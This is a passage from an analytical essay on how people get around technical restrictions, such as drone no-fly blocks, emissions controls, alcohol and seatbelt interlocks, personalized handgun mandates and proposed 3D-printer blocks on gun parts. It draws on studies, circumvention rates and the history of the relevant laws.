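About 18% of the detections were above 400 feet, the usual legal limit, which DJI's firmware did not enforce. Some of those pilots may have had permission, but many apparently broke the law. The firmware did enforce its own cap of 1,640 feet, and none of the detected drones exceeded it. The highest detection was at 1,606 feet.

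Behaviour varied from city to city. In Daytona Beach that May, the same kind of receiver tracked 192 flights by 73 DJI drones over 13 days, and AVweb reports that only 6.8% exceeded 400 feet. Embry-Riddle's *Drones Pose Increasing Risks to Aircraft, Study Confirms* reports that the researchers still judged that more than one flight in five posed an "unmitigated risk" to nearby aircraft and recommended wider use of geofencing. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that many of the findings don't generalize, because local waterways and a race track probably attracted many of the pilots.

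Close encounters are much rarer than flights that break a rule. Wallace, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions*, used drone detection data rather than pilots' sightings alone. Around Dallas-Fort Worth airport, they found 24 cases between August 2018 and July 2021 where a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft, according to General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023). DJI's blocks were in force throughout that period, and the area had nearly 460,000 drone flights, or about 19,000 for every close encounter.

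A later study, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), used Remote ID, which let it detect other makes as well. ASSURE is a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The researchers placed sensors near several airports and compared the flights they detected with FAA maps, which set a maximum drone height for each square of airspace around an airport. They also looked for a matching approval in the FAA's automated system.

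| Airport | Flights in mapped squares | Above the maximum height | Matched to an automated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 53% | 19% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 48% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 26% | 32% |

Some of the unmatched flights may have been unlawful, but others could have had a different kind of FAA permission that the researchers could not look up. Wilder (2025), in *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds*, makes the same point about flights above 400 feet. Lawful and unlawful flights were also hard to tell apart in Indianapolis on 24 July 2024, when the FAA closed the airspace over part of the city for a VIP visit and the sensors detected two DJI drones inside the closed area. From the flight paths, the researchers suspected that one belonged to the police. They were less sure about the other, which had a poor view of the protected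 site.

The sensors also missed many drones. FAA records from April 2025 listed Remote ID equipment for half of the registrations under commercial flying rules and 31% of recreational ones. The sensors had a range of at most 10 miles, and the researchers could not get access to the large hub airports they most wanted to study.

None of these studies reports how many drones had a restriction removed, so *b* for drones is unknown. The 53% at Columbus can't be used as an estimate because DJI's airport zones did not always match the FAA's maps, so an unmodified drone could fly above the FAA's maximum height without being blocked.

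### Diesel trucks with their emissions controls removed

Better counts of circumvention exist for pickup trucks, whose owners remove emissions controls to save on maintenance, use less fuel or get more power. Unlike a no-fly block, these controls clean the exhaust rather than prevent a use, but owners remove them in a similar way, by altering the vehicle's software. Removing them is illegal, with a civil penalty for individuals of up to $4,819 in 2020.

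The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used sales records from companies it had investigated to estimate how many diesel pickups had their emissions controls removed. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) counts each sale of the necessary software as one truck, because sellers usually tie a copy to one vehicle's identification number. EPA confirmed 352,109 trucks with their controls completely removed between 2009 and 2019, or 9% of the roughly 3.8 million diesel pickups of the relevant size from model year 2003 or later.

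Some of the records came from distributors who sold only part of a product's total sales. The agency assumed that each source covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales and scaled up the sales figures, reaching 557,478 trucks, or 15%. More than a third of that total is extrapolated. It also leaves out 12 products for which the agency had no sales data, and every truck whose owner had altered the software but kept the hardware.

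The agency stressed that it was describing its own cases, not estimating how common tampering is nationally. EPA (2023) acknowledged in a podcast that "no one really knows" what share of diesel trucks have been tampered with and that it could be as high as 40%. Rates also differ by region. The 2020 estimate was 26% of newer diesel pickups in North Dakota and 14% in Maryland.

In tests, a truck without its emissions controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as one that still had them. The agency calculated that the tampered trucks would add as much nitrogen oxide as more than 9 million additional compliant pickups, over twice the size of the actual fleet. A restriction can therefore keep working on 85% of devices and still lose most of its benefit if each circumvention does enough damage.

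### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath and logs starts, failed tests and signs of tampering, so researchers don't have to rely only on what drivers admit to. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Evaluation of the Washington State Ignition Interlock Pilot Program 2009* (2014) used these logs to follow drivers who had an interlock installed in 2009, many of them after a drink-driving offence.

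Washington State required an interlock in 23,117 cases that year, but companies installed only 12,957, or 56%. Among the 11,202 drivers with complete logs, 21% tampered with the device at least once. Some interfered with the wiring, and others used an air blower or had someone else give the breath sample. About 8% started the car fewer than ten times a month, compared with an average of 98, which suggests that some of them were driving a different car.

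The last two groups may overlap, but if the logs are typical, only 40% to 44% of the drivers who were supposed to have an interlock had one installed, never visibly tampered with it and used the car regularly.

The tampering rate also depends on the denominator. Those who tampered did so 11.6 times on average, or 2.4 times per driver across the whole group. A typical driver made about 1,200 attempts to start the car while the interlock was installed, so there was one act of tampering for every 500 attempts. But most of those attempts were presumably sober. The average driver also failed about eight breath tests when starting the car. If every act of tampering had put a drunk driver on the road, roughly a quarter of the drunken attempts would have succeeded. The rate is therefore 21% of drivers, 0.2% of all attempts or, on that assumption, about 25% of drunken attempts. The last is the most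 relevant to safety but also the least certain, because the logs include failed tampering and miss any that left no trace.

Drivers who tampered more often and those who rarely started the car were more likely to commit another alcohol offence within two years, though neither behaviour was a strong predictor. This is still evidence for the pattern in the invented drone example, where the people most likely to cause harm were also the most likely to get around the restriction.

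Interlocks prevented many drunken journeys despite the tampering. Fulkerson (2009), in *Ignition Interlock Monthly Data Reports*, found that the device had at least once stopped 44.6% of a sample of court-ordered users in Arkansas from driving while legally intoxicated. Two reviews cited in *Interlock Data Utilization*, a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concluded that interlocks reduce reoffending by two-thirds while installed. However, only about 20% of convicted drivers had interlocks in 2013. If those drivers were typical, a two-thirds reduction among them would lower reoffending across all convicted drivers by about 13%.

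Washington's own results were weaker. Among drivers with a second conviction, those with an interlock committed 26% fewer alcohol offences over two years than those without one. Among drivers with three or more convictions, the reduction was 28%. The commission found no significant difference among first offenders, more than a quarter of whom had the device removed within four months. The benefit usually disappears after removal. The drivers with interlocks had also chosen to comply with the requirement, so they may already have been more careful.

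### The seatbelt interlock of 1974

The seatbelt interlock that Congress abolished in 1974 applied to ordinary buyers of new cars, not just convicted drivers. 1974 models would not start until front-seat occupants sat down and then fastened or pulled out their belts. The interlock required this order because drivers had silenced an earlier warning buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them.

The regulator introduced the interlock with little testing. *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) describes only one government-funded trial of it, in which participants drove rental cars. A third of them said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

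Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, sent observers to 19 cities to record belt use and interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars by telephone. A third of the drivers said the seat belt interlock on their car had been defeated, most often by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13% sometimes got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. The remaining 54% did neither.

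Belt use in the 1974 cars fell as owners learned these tricks. In February, 64% of front-seat occupants wore both the lap and shoulder belts, but by November only 41% did. The figure for 1973 cars, which had only a light and buzzer, stayed between 3% and 6%. That gap exaggerates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new belt that joined the two parts permanently. By the end of the year, nearly half of drivers had found a way around the interlock, but 51% of occupants in the 1974 cars still wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in the 1973 cars.

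The seat-belt interlock also produced many false blocks. About 19% of drivers reported a malfunction, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, and half of those drivers were still driving with the fault. Overall, 59% of drivers viewed the interlock unfavourably and 36% favourably.

After the repeal, the regulator required only a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a 1976 test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board concludes that a potentially effective device can end up having no effect if it is so intrusive that people disable it, buy something else or lobby against it. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992, largely because most states passed laws requiring drivers to buckle up.

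A less irritating interlock might have survived. In a later trial by an insurance industry institute, the car would start but not go into gear until the driver had buckled up. About 80% of participants found this acceptable, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, while only 32% favoured an interlock on the ignition. Yet the gear interlock initially blocked all 16 participants who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to shifting into gear first. This caused them some annoyance without any benefit, since they would have buckled up anyway.

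### After DJI's blocks ended

Removing a restriction makes it possible to measure its effect. DJI began replacing its European no-fly blocks with warnings in 2024, a year before it did the same in the United States. When it defended the American change in January 2025, DJI said that the European updates had produced "no evidence of increased risk". It gave no figures with that statement, so risk may have stayed the same, or the company may have had no way of detecting a rise.

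The Tampa results give some reason to expect an increase, since pilots there rarely flew in zones that blocked them and often flew in zones that only warned them. ASSURE also predicted more flights into protected areas of the United States, but its researchers had collected their data before the American blocks ended and said the actual effect was unknown.

Comparing official reports of drone sightings before and after the change may not show its effect, because reports were rising even with the blocks in place. Wallace and colleagues recount that reports to the FAA rose from an average of 147 a month in 2016 to 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017. A further rise after 2025 could be a continuation of that trend. The number of drones, pilots' familiarity with the rules and the public's interest in reporting sightings can also change in the same period.

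People also report only a small fraction of the flights that matter. Around Daytona Beach, they reported 21 drones to the FAA in almost ten years, while ASSURE's sensors recorded 161 flights above the maximum permitted heights in about six months. With an average of two reports a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in six, so a doubling at one airport would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

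The effect of the American change is also hard to measure. The Los Angeles fires led to a burst of drone incursions in the days just before it, so comparing that January with the next could make it seem that removing the blocks reduced incursions. Owners received the change only when they updated their app, so some drones kept their blocks for longer. The change affected only DJI drones, but sighting reports seldom identify the make.

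Comparing regions would remove some of these problems. In 2024 DJI had started to lift its blocks in Europe but not in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents rose by 30% in Europe that year and by 25% in the United States. The American increase shows roughly what might have happened in Europe without the change, which leaves a rise of about 4% (1.30/1.25) to attribute to it. The result would still be wrong if something else, such as a new European drone law, affected only one region.

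Sensor data would allow a closer comparison between DJI drones and other makes inside the former no-fly areas. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes a follow-on project whose first period, November 2024 through December 2025, covers time before and after the American change. But other makes account for less than 4% of detected operations, so there may be too few of their flights near any one airport for a reliable comparison.

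A randomized trial would give the clearest estimate of a restriction's effect. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* describes two such trials of alcohol interlocks, which assigned 1,387 and 1,927 drivers to either an interlock group or a control group. DJI could have run a similar trial by lifting the blocks on a random selection of drones first. Instead it changed whole regions at a time, so any estimate relies on assumptions about what would have happened in those regions without the change.

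## Gun-safety mandates and the resistance of owners

American gun owners organized against personalized firearms before shops sold them, whereas drivers turned against the seatbelt interlock after using it. The gun owners pressured companies and dealers as well as legislators.

### The Smith & Wesson boycott

In the late 1990s, dozens of American cities sued gunmakers over the cost of gun violence, copying the tactics that had just won a settlement from the tobacco industry. Smith & Wesson, the country's largest gunmaker, faced more than 30 lawsuits. According to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history from the gun-control side, the company's chief executive, Ed Shultz, entered secret talks with the Clinton administration in January 2000.

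The two sides announced a deal on 17 March. According to HUD (2000), the federal housing department that led the talks, Smith & Wesson would spend 2% of its revenue developing personalized firearms and would build the technology into all its new designs within three years. The military and police could ask for exemptions. In return, the cities that joined the deal would drop their lawsuits.

Most of the terms covered matters unrelated to recognizing users, such as background checks, gun shows and magazine size. Dealers also had to accept a code of conduct to keep selling Smith & Wesson guns. The National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that these rules would apply to every gun in the store. Its chief lobbyist called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and gun owners began a boycott.

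Smith & Wesson's sales fell by 40% and it closed two factories, according to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*. Shultz was out of his job by September. In May 2001 the British owner sold the company for $15 million, after paying more than $100 million for it in 1987.

The boycott was only part of the cause, though a consultant who helped to restore the company's image called it "devastating". ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that month that handgun sales were dropping across the country, possibly because crime had fallen. One large shop in Georgia was selling about 20% less than a year earlier. If that shop was typical, Smith & Wesson would have lost a fifth of its sales anyway, and the boycott would explain a further drop of about a quarter. This estimate is rough, because one shop is a poor guide to a national market.

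It is also unclear how much of the anger concerned personalized firearms, because the same document contained many other terms that offended gun owners. Nobody found out how owners would have received the guns themselves. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and the company won its customers back by openly repudiating it and selling high-capacity pistols and an assault-style rifle.

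Other gunmakers did not join the deal. Glock had joined the talks in February and left in March, partly because its representative did not believe that personalized firearms were feasible. Andrew Cuomo, the housing secretary who negotiated the deal, later said that gunmakers also held out because they expected a Bush presidency to protect them from the lawsuits.

### New Jersey's trigger

In 2002, New Jersey passed the Childproof Handgun Law. Once a personalized handgun went on sale anywhere in the United States, the state's dealers would have 30 months before they could sell no other kind of handgun. According to NRA-ILA's *“Smart Guns,” Dumb Policy* (2023), this period would begin only after the state's attorney general determined that a manufacturer had delivered at least one production model to a dealer or wholesaler. Sales to the police were exempt.

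Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who sponsored the law, wanted it to encourage "research, development and manufacture". Because ordinary handguns would disappear from shops across the state, a start-up with no other products stood to gain a lot, and an established gunmaker stood to lose its existing sales there. Gun owners who had no objection to the technology now also had a reason to stop the first sale, wherever it took place.

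That nearly happened in 2014, when a shop in California and another in Maryland announced that they would stock the iP1, a German pistol that unlocks near its matching watch. Andy Raymond, co-owner of the Maryland shop, thought it might suit people who had avoided guns because of their children. Both shops dropped their plans after receiving many angry calls and messages. Raymond said he also received several death threats, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*.

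In May of that year the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, sued to make New Jersey's acting attorney general, John Hoffman, report on whether a personalized handgun was available. He found that none was. *New Jersey won't be selling smart guns exclusively, attorney general says* reports that the iP1 did not qualify because anyone close enough to the watch could fire it. The two dealers had therefore faced threats over a pistol that, under the state's interpretation, would not have started the countdown to the mandate.

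Hoffman's finding also showed that the law discouraged reliable personalization. A company could sell a weakly personalized pistol without affecting New Jersey, but selling one that reliably distinguished its owner from other people would have led to a ban on ordinary handguns there. Makers could therefore expect more opposition as their pistols improved.

Weinberg offered to repeal the mandate if the NRA would publicly agree not to obstruct the technology. She said she got no reply.

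### One gun on the shelf

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning personalized handguns* (2019) replaced the mandate with a much milder one in July 2019. Dealers can still sell ordinary handguns, but once a state commission has approved a personalized model, every dealer must offer at least one. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Availability of personalized handguns for purchase; posting of roster; inspections* (2023) gives dealers 60 days after the first approval to comply. They must display the gun prominently, with a sign explaining its features, and order another within 21 days of selling the last one. The police inspect each shop at least every two years.

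The New Jersey Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission began meeting only in 2022. In June 2023 it adopted nine standards, which are listed in its *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023). The first three largely repeat the state's legal definition of a personalized handgun. The fourth excludes guns that fire when mishandled, and others cover the maker's licences and deceptive packaging.

None of the nine standards sets a minimum rate at which the gun must recognize its owner. A pistol that rejected its owner on every tenth attempt could satisfy all of them as written. The commission had looked for reliability standards in general use in the industry and found only one, a test of rough handling. The National Institute of Justice had set a limit of one malfunction per 2,000 rounds seven years earlier, but it applied to police pistols. The NRA complained that the standards ignored real-world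 reliability, and on this point the text supports the complaint. The commission could still add a recognition requirement to its testing rules, since New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Application, testing, criteria for approval* (2023) requires an independent laboratory to test each gun.

Whether the law ever takes effect depends most on the ninth standard, which requires an application to come from the manufacturer or an authorized distributor or dealer, or to have the consent of one of them. Biofire's chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, had already told The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, "There is not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion." Biofire sells its pistol only through its own website, so it probably has no dealer who could apply against its wishes. Free State's ring-operated Sentry is the more likely candidate because it has partner dealers, who could apply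 if they wanted to force their competitors to stock it.

*Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, 2023) announced the standards before the commission had written its testing rules or created an application form. In April 2025, the commission's web page, *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General), still said that the commission "is creating" the approval process. New Jersey's roster was probably still empty in late 2026, though this is unconfirmed. An approval would have required more than 300 shops to stock a personalized handgun, but in July 2026 the Maryland Handgun Roster Board described sales as limited to a few online channels and partner dealers.

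The Maryland board's report also describes New Jersey's rules as "repealed". The state did repeal its ban on ordinary handguns, but the stocking duty remains law and will take effect once one gun is approved.

### What owners object to

Gun owners have several separate objections to personalized firearms, and an answer to one may do nothing for the others.

The most practical objection is that the gun may not fire in an emergency. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade group, worried in 2014 that every design then in development relied on batteries and electronics. Scott Bach, who led the NRA's New Jersey affiliate, asked what would happen if an owner had injured the hand that activates the gun, or if a spouse needed it while the owner was out. A maker can accommodate a spouse by letting the owner authorize several people. An injured hand is a harder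 problem, and solving it depends on whether the gun has another way to recognize its user.

The NRA's test of the iP1 gave owners many reasons to worry. The pistol took 20 minutes to pair with its watch at first, and after that it still needed at least seven button presses and 12 seconds before it could fire. Misfires were common. The NRA was not a neutral tester, but its measurements were specific, and a gun that performed this way would be nearly useless against an intruder already in the house.

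In the Johns Hopkins survey, 70% of gun owners expressed concern about reliability, but that does not establish whether they would buy the gun. Someone can worry about the electronics and still want the gun for a house with children, while someone else may approve of the idea for other people and never consider owning one. Sales figures would show what owners choose, but none of the manufacturers discloses them.

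Other owners fear that a voluntary product will become compulsory. Keane's group and the NRA both say they oppose mandates, not the technology. Their objection is credible because New Jersey's first law would have removed ordinary handguns from shops. Donald Sebastian, who ran research at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thought some supporters of gun control might secretly hope for that result. He told WHYY, for *A Jersey mystery*, that the institute had not wanted to take sides.

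Owners' distrust of remote control would remain even if every state promised never to pass a mandate. The NRA asked why the iP1 had a "kill switch" that third parties could use to disable it. Biofire's pistol has no radio, and Lodestar says that nobody can disable its gun remotely, but owners have to take the makers' word for this until someone independent examines the electronics.

Price may deter owners who have none of these fears. The Massachusetts General Court's *Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology Final Report* (2025) repeats Kloepfer's estimate that a personalized firearm costs four times as much to manufacture as an ordinary one. Lodestar has since launched a pistol at about two-thirds of Biofire's starting price, so the difference may shrink. The Maryland board adds that each current model suits only a narrow purpose. It considers the Biofire pistol suitable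 for the home but not for hunting or carrying outside. Someone who wants a gun for several purposes would have to buy more than one.

### Did the mandate hold the technology back?

Weinberg conceded in 2014 that her law had done "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do". Biofire makes the same argument to state legislatures and regulators on its own initiative, citing New Jersey as proof that mandates slow or prevent adoption.

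The Maryland board finds some support for this in its own annual reports. The board noticed real change in the technology only in the past few years, "roughly corresponding" to the end of New Jersey's original mandate.

That timing is weak evidence that the mandate mattered, because many other things changed between 2002 and 2023. For example, phone makers turned fingerprint readers and infrared face recognition into cheap, mass-produced parts, and Biofire's pistol uses both. The same sequence of events would have followed if better sensors had made the difference and the mandate had no effect. The board itself says it doesn't objectively know why Colt, Remington and FN gave up.

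The events of 2014 are better evidence because they show how the law discouraged sales. Two dealers wanted to sell a personalized pistol but backed out after opponents cited the New Jersey law. Hoffman then ruled that the iP1 did not qualify under the law, so selling it could no longer trigger the state's mandate. Even so, as far as the Maryland board knows, Armatix never sold the pistol in the United States. Dealers may still have been afraid, or Armatix may have concluded that Americans would not buy a gun that performed so badly.

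Several obstacles are older than New Jersey's law. In the late 1990s, Colt's pistol had problems with damaged parts and slow unlocking. Gunmakers learned from the boycott of Smith & Wesson in 2000 that cooperating with gun control could provoke a boycott. After the Newtown school shooting of 2012, Steve Morton, a Connecticut entrepreneur, told WHYY that he had abandoned his own design more than a decade earlier, after ridicule, harassment and financial strain. He must have stopped around the time the law passed, or before.

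The sensors were also less ready than their supporters believed. Bryan Miller, who campaigned for the 2002 law, said that gunmakers knew how to make these guns and refused because of the delay clause. Bach said that the technology did not exist. The New Jersey Institute of Technology had a working prototype with 32 sensors in the grip and, according to Sebastian, a recognition rate above 99%. At a 99% rate, a gun would fail to recognize its user about 60 times in the 6,000 draws of the later federal test for police pistols, which allows only 30 malfunctions in total.

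The institute also ran out of funding, and no gunmaker took up its sensor. This explanation overlaps with Biofire's, though. Investors had good reason to avoid a product whose first sale would set off a national campaign, so the mandate may have deterred some investment.

If the mandate had been the main obstacle, large gunmakers should have returned after its repeal in July 2019. Seven years later, the Maryland board knew of none that planned to. All the current models come from small companies with no ordinary handgun business to protect, and most of those companies had been working on their designs for years. Even so, the law probably delayed the technology by keeping it out of shops.

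Biofire opposes even the milder duty to stock one gun. Kloepfer says he wants good relations with gun shops and that imposing paperwork on them "does the opposite". The direct burden is small, since all 300 shops together would spend about $300,000 to buy one Lodestar pistol each, and each could then sell its gun. Weinberg thought manufacturers should worry about making a good product instead. But Biofire needs customers from the same community that threatened the two dealers, so it has a commercial reason to oppose mandates whether or not they slow the technology. It also told The Trace in 2023 that it was years away from being able to fill wholesale orders.

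Margot Hirsch, whose foundation supports gun-safety technology, does not sell pistols but reached a similar view. She said the first law "didn't work, and they didn't learn their lesson", and that the commission was setting technical standards without real experts. Its members at the time included a pediatric emergency doctor, a police lieutenant and the inventor of a biometric gun lock.

Biofire does not avoid all state lists. It sought approval in Maryland, and Massachusetts added the company's pistol to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Approved Firearms Roster* (2026) on 14 February 2025. Approval in those states lets a company sell its gun, while approval in New Jersey would also oblige hundreds of shops to stock one.

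### Massachusetts prefers a tax break

The Massachusetts legislature created a 13-member commission in 2024 to study personalized firearms and microstamping, which marks each fired cartridge case with a code that identifies the gun. The members included legislators, police officers and a representative of the National Shooting Sports Foundation. They discussed a personalized-firearm mandate, but Kloepfer told them it would be hard to enforce in such a young industry and that his company objected on principle. The commission recommended a temporary sales tax exemption instead.

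Its votes, on 29 July 2025, show where the disagreement lay.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require microstamping on newly registered semi-automatic handguns, once the state finds it viable | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Exempt personalized firearms from sales tax for five years | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Exempt them only if the buyer trades in an ordinary gun | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Submit the report and end the commission's work | 8 | 3 | 2 |

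The trade group's representative, Jake McGuigan, voted for the unconditional tax break and against everything else. So did the minority leaders' appointees, Representative Donald Berthiaume and Senator Peter Durant, who attached a dissenting brief to the report. All three were willing to subsidize a personalized firearm that an owner had chosen, but not to make the subsidy depend on giving up an ordinary one. Their votes fit the industry's claim that it objects to compulsion and not to the technology. Senators Lydia Edwards and John Keenan, who supported the microstamping mandate, cast the two votes against both tax breaks.

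A tax break is a weak incentive at these prices. Massachusetts charges 6.25% sales tax, so a buyer would save about $94 on Biofire's cheapest package. That offsets little of a fourfold difference in manufacturing cost, and it doesn't reassure owners who doubt that the gun will fire. The commission also asked the state to study purchases during the exemption, which could at last produce some sales figures.

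The trade-in version would have cost the state the same amount per gun and might have done more for safety, because an owner who buys a personalized pistol but keeps an ordinary one still has a gun that a child could fire. But fewer owners would probably agree to trade in a gun.

This commission, too, misstated New Jersey's law. Its report says that the 2019 revision requires "firearms manufacturers" to keep a personalized firearm in stock, but the duty falls on retail dealers.

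### Printers that refuse gun parts

In 2026, New York and California moved the restriction from guns to 3D printers, which build objects layer by layer from plastic or other material. Some people use these printers at home to make guns without serial numbers, known as ghost guns, and the two states want the printers to block such jobs.

On 27 May, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a requirement for blocking technology in 3D printers as part of the state budget, Chapter 55 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). Everytown for Gun Safety (2026), which campaigned for the measure, called New York the first state to require the technology. The requirement does not yet bind sellers. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* explains that a task force must first recommend standards, and that the state can act against sellers only once regulations are in place. According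 to Barros Farrar in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, the planned date is 2029, but it can slip if experts find that the technology isn't ready.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2047 into law on 26 September, along with nine other bills (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The law's main requirement depends on a technical standard from ASTM International, a private standards organization, but ASTM has not written that standard (Morales, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, 2026).

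The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to check every three months, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology that demonstrates the technology is feasible. Once it finds one, the department has up to two years to publish its own requirements, and the restriction on sales begins a year after that. If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and took the full two years, the restriction would begin in July 2030. If ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

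Legislators weakened the bill considerably before it passed. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) preserves earlier versions that would have stopped sales of non-compliant printers in 2029 whether or not ASTM acted. The California Senate's *AB 2047* analysis describes another provision that was dropped, which would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The final law makes it unlawful to sell a printer without the technology but sets no specific penalty, and it does not forbid owners from removing the restriction. Unlawfully making a gun with a modified printer remains a crime under older laws.

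Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that the law exempts printers people already own, although its restriction on sales has no explicit exception for someone who later sells a used one. The law also exempts printers that only make film props.

### How a printer would recognize a gun

A 3D printer receives either a design file, which describes an object's shape, or a list of instructions for moving the print head. 3D Printing Industry reported that an earlier version of the California bill would have had software examine both. In New York, according to Barros Farrar, the software would compare each design with a database of known gun parts and block any that was sufficiently similar.

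The word "sufficiently" leaves open how close a match must be, a choice that also arises in setting a fingerprint reader's threshold. An exact copy of a known file is easy to recognize, but recognizing an altered copy requires a looser comparison, which will also match more harmless objects. Many gun parts resemble pipes, hooks and other things that people commonly print, and the same part may be usable both in a gun and for something harmless.

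Lawful print jobs vastly outnumber unlawful ones, so even a small error rate would block many lawful objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start a million print jobs and 100 of them are gun parts. Software that caught 90% of the gun parts and wrongly stopped 0.1% of everything else would block 90 gun parts and about 1,000 lawful objects. Preventing a gun is well worth blocking a plant pot, but people determined to make guns will look for designs that escape detection. As they succeed, the software will catch fewer gun parts and still block about 1,000 lawful objects.

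Either the printer or a remote server could compare each print job with gun designs, and Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* describes problems with both. Printers would need to be much smarter to make the comparison themselves, which could drive small manufacturers out of business. A server could make it for cheap printers and receive new gun designs immediately, but customers would have to upload every job. A company would then see customers' inventions before they were patented, and nobody could print during an outage.

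The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the technology New York requires cannot work. It also warns that people who resell outdated printers could be liable, while anyone set on making guns could build a printer from widely available equipment. Other critics fear that once every printer screens print jobs, companies and governments will forbid more objects, such as copyrighted spare parts or protest symbols. David Tobin, a video producer who led opposition to the California bill, says that the guns in question are already illegal and that the states should enforce existing laws.

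Supporters are counting on inconvenience to deter many people. Moms Demand Action cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. A block that deterred one such person at the start would prevent many guns from being made, but someone who has made 27 guns may not give up easily.

ASTM could write a standard for California's 3D printing law that doesn't demand perfect detection, and one that covered only close copies of known designs would be feasible today. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, goes too far in arguing that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law is "effectively neutered". California might not accept such a modest standard, though, since a determined user could get past it by altering a design.

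ASTM may also have little incentive to hurry. Its committees write standards by consensus, and they include manufacturers, who would bear the cost of this one. New Jersey's approval process stalls if no maker or dealer applies, and California's could stall if the printer industry declines to help write a standard. Manufacturers that oppose the law can defeat it without a court ruling or a repeal if no standard exists by July 2029.

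## Why DJI dropped its no-fly blocks, and what drone laws require

DJI added its no-fly blocks voluntarily and never faced a mandate like the ones for guns and 3D printers. It could therefore remove them with a software update, and from 2024 it did so in one region after another.

According to DJI (2025), the change came first to Europe, reaching the UK and several EU countries in January 2024. DJI started with countries such as Belgium, Germany and France, whose official drone maps already met the technical standards. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI scheduled the rest of the EU for January 2025. American pilots could install the update from 13 January 2025. On 17 November 2025, DJI began converting its remaining no-fly zones to "Enhanced Warning Zones", with agricultural drones to follow from December.

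It is unclear whether this last step included mainland China, but DJI probably kept its blocks there. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reported that the change applied everywhere. But DJI's announcement refers to "all remaining international markets", and a company based in Shenzhen would not normally count China among them. A month later, Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025) described Chinese owners who were still altering drones to get past no-fly zones, though some of those drones may have come from other makers.

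DJI planned to close its unlock request service in early 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether it did so on schedule. Drones that only warn their pilots don't need unlocks, but those with old software still have their old blocks. DJI said the American update covered "most" of its consumer and enterprise products, so once the service closes, owners of other models could be left with blocks that nobody will lift.

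### DJI's reasons and its critics

DJI defended the American change by arguing that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for where a drone flies. Pilots are responsible, but a block can prevent a dangerous flight that the law would otherwise punish afterward. Trucks can likewise have speed limiters even though their drivers are legally responsible for how they drive.

The company also pointed out that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. PetaPixel reports that the FAA confirmed it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". The lack of a mandate meant DJI was free to remove the blocks, but it does not show that they were useless, because regulators had little reason to require geofencing while the largest maker was already doing it.

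Geofencing may have helped DJI avoid a mandate. After close calls at New York's Kennedy airport in the summer of 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require it. DJI announced its GEO system that November. In Fortune (2015), the lawyer Kevin Pomfret called it an example of industry responding to pressure from regulators and perhaps holding off "draconian legislation". Schumer's proposal did not become law, and the FAA turned to Remote ID instead. By 2025, DJI's main political problem in the United States was its Chinese ownership, which geofencing could not address.

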